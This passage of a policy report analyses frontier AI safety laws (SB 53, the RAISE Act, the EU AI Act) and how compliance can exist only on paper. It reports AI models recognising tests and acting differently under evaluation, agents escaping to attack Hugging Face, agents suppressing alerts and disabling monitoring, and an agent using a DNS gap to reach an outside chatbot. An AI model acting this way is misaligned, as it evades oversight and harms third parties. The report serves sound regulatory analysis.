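| Nurses become harder to hire | 30% → 33% | 28% → 40% | 3 points worse | 9 points better |

In the first row, the homes under the rule improved by 6 points less than the comparison homes, which improved by 12 points with no rule. A minister could still announce the regulated homes' 6-point improvement as a success. In the second row, the rule probably prevented a much larger rise, but a newspaper could report that it had failed.

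As in the study of American credit card fees, this assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, so the evaluator needs data from several earlier periods to check. If the regulated homes had already been improving more slowly for years, the rule did not cause the gap.

The sample also has to be large enough. If inspectors check 1,000 nights in each group before the rule and 1,000 after, chance alone could shift the estimate by five or six points in either direction. The true margin of error is wider, because nights in the same home resemble one another. If the failure threshold is five points, inspectors therefore need to check at least four times as many nights, which would roughly halve the margin.

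When a rule covers everybody, a regulator can apply it to firms at different dates, ideally set by lottery, or compare the product with a similar one outside the rule, as researchers did with American business credit cards. Places that already had a similar rule can also serve as a comparison, as did the 15 states that already required written agreements with home buyers. If a rule covers only a handful of companies, as AI safety rules tend to, there may be no good comparison. The next best option is to write down a forecast of what would happen without the rule and compare the results with that.

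### When more incident reports are good news

Some conduct leaves no payroll record, so regulators require firms to report incidents. The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = true incidents × share noticed × share reported

A rise from 2 reports to 20 could follow from very different changes, as these invented figures show.

| | True incidents | Share noticed | Share reported | Reports |
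|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| After, with better detection and safer work | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| After, with more dangerous work | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |

An inspector can tell the last two apart by separately estimating the share of incidents the firm notices and the share of those it reports. For the first, the inspector arranges 50 harmless test incidents and counts how many the firm detects. For the second, the inspector compares the firm's internal log with what it sent to the regulator. If the firm detected 40 of the 50 tests and reported 20 of the 40 real incidents in its log, the true number of incidents is about 20 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 50. If it detected 5 of the 50 tests and reported 20 of 100 logged incidents, the true number is about 20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 1,000.

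Test incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the true number is higher than the estimate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used a similar check on a monitor that looks for models cheating in tests. It ran the monitor on cases its staff had identified by hand to see how many the monitor missed, and still treated the final count of cheating cases as a lower bound.

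The regulator should also consider how much work the firm did. A thousand incidents is the same rate as a hundred if the firm handled ten times as many jobs. The severity of the incidents can help explain a rise in reports, because firms find it hard to overlook or hide the worst ones. If minor reports multiply while serious ones stay level, the cause is more likely to be better reporting than more incidents.

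A 2026 case shows how much the number of known incidents depends on the search. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The known total had risen by a third without any new incident, and the error surfaced because an outsider was about to look at the records.

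### Measures that stop working once they are rewarded

If the regulator praises firms that report few incidents and investigates firms that report many, managers have a reason to report less. In the safer firm above, they could cut the share of incidents reported from 50% to 10%. Reports would fall from 20 to 4, while the true number of incidents stayed the same. Making the work safer would cost more and take longer. If the regulator instead rewards a high number of reports, firms can file trivial ones.

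A statistic that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people are under pressure to change it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Mexico's pension companies, for example, rearranged their fees to score well on the government's index.

A practical defence is to collect a second measure that firms aren't rewarded for improving and check whether the two move together. For American hospitals, for example, the compliance figures alone would not have shown how little the number publishing usable prices had grown.

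### The Volkswagen emissions case

Volkswagen sold cars that behaved differently when they were being tested. Before a car goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer must show that it meets emissions limits in a standard laboratory test. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016.

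Manufacturers already had to retest cars after selling them, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme revealed a problem with Volkswagen's cars, according to Yacobucci (2015), *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress. The cars' software could recognise an official test, so more tests of the same kind would probably have produced more passes.

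Outsiders found the gap, partly by luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know whether diesel cars could be clean on real roads, as European governments had assumed. It hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to the university's research centre, CAFEE (2019). The engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and up mountain roads.

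*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times. The same two cars emitted about half the limit or less in the laboratory of California's air regulator. The third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hills.

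That did not prove cheating, because the sample was three cars and hard driving raises emissions in compliant vehicles too. Later ICCT research found that diesel cars certified in laboratories emitted on average 2.3 times the limits in real use, so the problem was much wider than one company's software. Volkswagen at first blamed a fault and offered a recall. Only further investigation by the EPA and California's regulator established that the software was deliberate. In 2017 the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

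In September 2015, the EPA added screening for test-detecting software to its checks. Several governments, including those of China and India, now test emissions on the road, where software cannot easily distinguish a test from an ordinary drive.

### AI models that recognise tests

AI developers and governments test models before release, partly to see whether they behave as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

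AI models can often recognise tests without being programmed to, unlike Volkswagen's cars, because many tests have obvious features that real use lacks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work. It labelled 99% to 100% of standard tests as tests, but only 5% of real conversations, relying mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records and found that all could tell tests from real use far better than chance. The newest model in each company's family did best.

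A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If a model suspected a test in 96% of test episodes but only 5% of real ones, and suspicion caused a difference of that size, testers would measure an unsafe rate of about 25% while users would face about 38%. But suspicion may not be the cause, since the episodes that prompt it may differ in other ways.

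An experiment can give better evidence of cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative.

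Models can also do worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they studied. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. A regulator therefore can't correct test scores by lowering them all by the same amount.

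This weakens any rule that treats a passed test as evidence of how a model will behave in use. A pass may mean that the model behaves well, or only that it behaves well when it recognises a test. UK AISI and Anthropic have disagreed over which explains the better behaviour of some newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training can make the two explanations harder to separate. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, the models acted covertly less often in tests but also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

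Better reporting would help. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### What evidence from real use can add

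Williams and colleagues used real conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each off at a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, which gave a forecast for each kind. After release, the same graders measured the new model's real conversations. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts and hypotheses before looking at those results, as evaluators of a rule should.

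GPT-5.2 labelled only 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. Where the frequency of prohibited content changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But on average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. The worst forecast was that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2.

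The main gap in sampling conversations is rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Tests that provoke such failures are still necessary, even if models recognise that they are being tested.

Access is another problem, because the best data belong to the developers. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of conversations instead, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 rather than 1.75. Developers can invite outsiders in. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment tests. But such access is up to the developer. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had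 bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

Evidence from real use also depends on what share of incidents is noticed. Developers increasingly use one AI model to watch another, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. A regulator should therefore have the monitors checked against known cases for each new model. Otherwise, a fall in reported incidents may only mean the monitors are missing more of them.

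## What frontier AI safety rules require, and where paper compliance is possible

By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. New York's rules start on 1 January 2027. The US government also examines some models before release, under an arrangement it calls voluntary. The state laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, while the European law also requires them to test their models and reduce the risks they find.

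| Rule | Status | Who is covered | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
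| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US pre-release access | Since June 2026 | Top models, with no published threshold | Federal government | No fine, but see below |

An operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

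The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.1 million an hour, so California's maximum for one violation is less than an hour's revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including deciding that a model is dangerous, using outside evaluators and preventing theft of its models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. The company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the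 new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

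When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of these risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

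Developers with lower revenue have some of these duties, including reporting incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The current text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), closely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also includes a power to make detailed rules, whereas California's officials would need a new law to tighten SB 53 in that way. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a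 new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a frontier law that Illinois has also enacted.

### The European Union and the US government

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including by trying to provoke bad behaviour), reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand information, test a model itself and, in serious cases, have the Commission order the provider to withdraw it.

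Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each company decides for itself what level of each risk is acceptable.

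The amendments the EU adopted in June 2026 mostly concern other parts of the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists later deadlines for some duties and a ban on AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent. For frontier developers, the most relevant change clarifies when the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises products that a company builds on its own model.

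The American arrangement is the hardest to describe because the government has published so little about it. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licence. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A developer that declines to cooperate therefore risks a more serious penalty than any state fine, but it can't look up what would trigger that penalty.

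### Duty by duty

These rules impose four types of duty: publishing, reporting to officials, testing, and limiting conduct. The last column of the table is a forecast of how a developer could most easily comply with each one on paper without changing its practice.

| Duty | Where | Type | Likeliest route of absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California, New York | Publishing, plus limits that the company writes itself | Commitments too vague for anyone to prove a breach |
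| Publish a report on each new model | California, New York | Publishing | Training the model with less than 10^26 operations |
| Report critical incidents | California, New York | Reporting | Deciding that an incident falls below the definition |
| Summarise risks from internal use | California | Reporting | A general summary that officials cannot check |
| Make no misleading statements about risk | California | Limiting | Saying less |
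| Evaluate models, including with hostile prompts | EU | Testing | Tests that are too easy or that models recognise |
| Reduce systemic risks | EU | Limiting | Choosing a generous level of acceptable risk |
| Report serious incidents | EU | Reporting | Not searching hard for them |
| Give officials early access | US | Testing | Releasing a version that differs from the one they tested |

The first duty is stronger than it looks, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework even if nobody is hurt. But the more specific the framework, the greater the legal risk, and a company that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" takes almost none.

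### Which models the thresholds cover

Training compute seems a better test of what a rule covers than the one in New York City's hiring law, where employers decide how much weight their software carries. A developer can count operations and knows roughly how many it will use before training starts. But outsiders cannot see the count, and the link between compute and capability is weakening.

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* reported that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. It added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

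Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer under SB 53, so it still needs a published framework. The law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models. The other main duties depend on the individual model. The company must publish a risk report only when it releases a new frontier model, and the law encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving smaller ones. If Anthropic counts compute as the law does, most of its 2026 releases needed no report. It publishes long reports on its models anyway, but could lawfully stop doing so for those below the threshold.

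The law counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes to the model, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But it does not mention the compute that another model uses to generate training data, which the EU Act's preamble explicitly counts. The models in the next table are invented.

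| Model | Training | Generating training data | California's total | EU total | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large run, then reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 | none | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Both |
| B: new model taught by a larger one | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | EU only |
| C: small model taught by a larger one | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | EU only |

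Model B is the important case for California. It could be as capable as Model A, and the same company could even own the larger model that generated its training data. California's Attorney General might argue that generating the data was part of training Model B, but the law's wording does not clearly support that.

Europe's lower threshold will keep covering models of a given capability for longer than California's, though not forever. Suppose the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 2 × 10^25 in 2027, well under California's threshold but still about twice Europe's. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, so a developer below the threshold is not necessarily exempt.

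California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature would then have to enact any change.

SB 53's whistleblower rules partly fill the gap, because they protect staff who disclose catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's general models, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed a problem outside their job duties would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments.

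### A cyberattack that did not count as an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

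The wording explains why. A critical safety incident has to be one of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

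Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and no one has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. The last definition comes closest to fitting the attack, but the company is the first to judge whether its agents deceived it and whether the risk rose materially. The definition also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had opposed an earlier, stricter bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. OpenAI also wants the law to cover conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would help, but the stage of development was probably not the main obstacle. SB 53's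 reporting form already includes a question about internal use, so it anticipates incidents before release. The requirement for death, injury or catastrophic damage excluded far more incidents.

The European code would more plausibly have applied, because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days. A company could still argue that an experimental model was not yet on the European market.

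SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those cases did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident, the state's first annual report could show hardly any incidents.

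### Alleged breaches and the state's response

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has made the most detailed allegations under SB 53. Its first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research when the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026).

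If OpenAI did mean that, the release broke no promise. But the dispute shows the weakness of limits that companies write for themselves, since OpenAI both wrote the unclear sentence and was the first to interpret it.

The second set of allegations is harder to attribute to wording. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company committed to placing every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers named in the European code. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

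OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements. That description is close to what sociologists call decoupling. It does not prove that the work was unsafe, and OpenAI rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", its highest level. But OpenAI seems to have made three releases in a row without an assessment that it had promised and that SB 53 made enforceable.

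The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. Three maximum fines would total $3 million, but the total could be higher because the law does not specify whether four missing tiers for one model count as one violation or four.

No public case has yet tested those allegations. The state's main action arose from the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

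The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Other states' attorneys general had also relied on older consumer protection and data privacy laws in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). The reliance on older laws probably has more to do with SB 53's definitions than with the seriousness of the attack. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because California's unfair competition law lets the state penalise business practices that break other laws.

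The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an insecure environment, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims. Even so, the state obtained the count of more than 80 losses of control through an investigation, not through the reports its AI safety law requires.

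The complaint also notes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery has no effect until the company discovers the incident.

### What expert readers found

Before the state laws took effect, published safety frameworks left a lot out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%, so part of the problem was unwillingness to match competitors rather than a lack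 of known methods.

The researchers graded documents, so a low score doesn't establish that a company's work is careless. Documents can also make a company's work look better than it is, and METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic gives an example. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

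Anthropic allowed that scrutiny, but a company that wanted only paper compliance would not have. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but does not require the developer to use any or to show them unpublished material.

### Arguments over starting with transparency

Supporters of laws like SB 53 argue that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed safety standards. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that acting early may lock bad policies into law, while waiting may leave the public exposed. It proposes that companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This caution is supported by the fact that models are hard to test when they can recognise tests. If legislators had set a pass mark in 2025, the law might now rely on a test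 that the newest models recognise.

These documents are for regulators, staff, journalists and outside experts, unlike credit card notices, which few borrowers read. The Midas Project could make its allegations only because OpenAI had to publish a framework and follow it. Before SB 53, a developer that dropped a promise in its framework risked criticism but not a state fine.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a national law should go further than SB 53. The group wants developers to have a duty not to release models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and wants agencies to be able to set and enforce standards. It also argues that SB 53 would be hard to keep up to date as a national law. Under the act, an agency recommends new definitions each year but lawmakers must enact them,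 and Congress passes far fewer bills than California's legislature, which passes hundreds of substantive ones a year. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies.

The first year's evidence suggests that critics were right about enforcement and supporters were right about information. Outsiders could check what companies published, and they found apparent gaps within weeks of a release. But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to fix the environment its agents escaped from, or even to tell the state about the escape. Verification has come mostly from the Attorney General's general powers and from companies that invited reviewers in.

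California is now considering stronger rules. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. A November report from his administration recommends baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during training as well as before release, wider incident reporting, and a power to order a dangerous model shut down. It also recommends letting the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful versions of itself (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

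These proposals would add testing and limits to a law that now mainly requires publishing and reporting. They are still recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

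## Drafting a frontier AI duty so that practice has to change

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but lets the developer decide what to promise in it, so a developer can comply fully with a weak framework without changing its practices.

A drafter could close this gap by rewriting the duty one decision at a time. In the clauses below, the old wording condenses SB 53. The new wording is only an illustration, and a legislature would need to check its numbers with engineers.

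### Scope

The old wording is "The framework applies to the developer's frontier models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 operations to train." The new wording is "The framework applies to every model the developer trains, tests or uses if the model took more than 10^25 operations to train or performs about as well as the developer's released frontier models on tests that the regulator chooses. It applies from the first time the model can run code."

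The old wording gives a developer two ways to get around it. The developer can use a larger model to help train a capable one that stays below the threshold, or it can write its framework mainly for the models it sells. OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its Frontier Governance Framework to released models, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. Yet the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

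Comparing capabilities may be precise enough for a statute, since OpenAI already does it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is a version of GPT-5.6.

The new wording would mean more reviews for developers, because they train many models that never reach customers. Capability tests can understate what a model can do, for instance if it detects the test and performs below its ability, so the clause keeps a compute threshold as well.

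### Conduct required

The old wording is: "The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, and the developer must follow it." The new wording is: "For every covered model, the developer must (a) train and test it without an internet connection, unless a named manager has recorded a reason for connecting it; (b) monitor every session in which the model uses tools; (c) be able to stop all the model's output within one minute of an order; and (d) review the model and its safeguards before staff use it in their ordinary work, and again before release. The framework must explain how the developer does this. A change that weakens the framework takes effect 30 days after the regulator receives it."

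This rules out vague commitments, because an inspector can watch each of the four things happen. It also stops a company from keeping its serious promises in a document the state can't enforce. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company that writes a separate, less demanding framework for its legal duties may be able to limit the state's fines to violations of that framework.

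OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, shows that a large developer can build such controls into its operations. According to 日本時事新聞, the company divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and reviews the model and its safeguards before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training alone can yet prevent harm. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find the gaps first. Once staff begin using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour.

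OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system of the same name, which tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. The delay occurs because those servers store each permission briefly before checking it again.

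OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and says the new security requirements have delayed its research. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate how much computing monitoring adds in total.

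### The default

The old wording has no equivalent rule, so training and release go ahead unless somebody stops them. Under the new wording, the developer's systems must block the release of any model that has no matching signed review, stop a job 30 minutes after an alert unless a named person has recorded why the alert is harmless, and automatically log every alert, override and halt.

An incident at OpenAI shows why a rule on halting AI systems should specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a training task found a gap in the settings of the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the job. OpenAI then paused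 training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

A month earlier, the company had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September they took about five times as long. A 35-second halt would have saved little of that time, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop. Under the new clause, the job stops unless staff act to keep it running.

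The lock on releases would work like this:

1. The release system computes a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
2. It looks for a review with the same fingerprint and the digital signatures of two named reviewers.
3. If it finds none, the servers that answer customers refuse to load the model.
4. A senior manager can override the refusal in an emergency, but the system then notifies the regulator at once.

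People in a hurry may skip a review that only a staff rule requires. If a lock blocks release until the review is done, forgetting the review delays the release, so the product team has a strong reason to complete it. The lock also creates friction, because developers update their models often and every update changes the fingerprint the lock checks. The regulator could let one review cover a month of minor updates, but it would need to define "minor", perhaps as a small percentage of the original training compute, or companies would describe large updates as minor.

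The log has to sit on separate machines that accept new entries but no changes. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Automatic halts will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 monitored sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, or ten a day. If staff explain nine of them in time, the system stops one harmless job a day, which the researcher can resume later. The more serious problem is that researchers will want a less sensitive monitor because it would interrupt them less often. A regulator therefore has to test the monitor as well as the halt.

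### Enforcement and the penalty arithmetic

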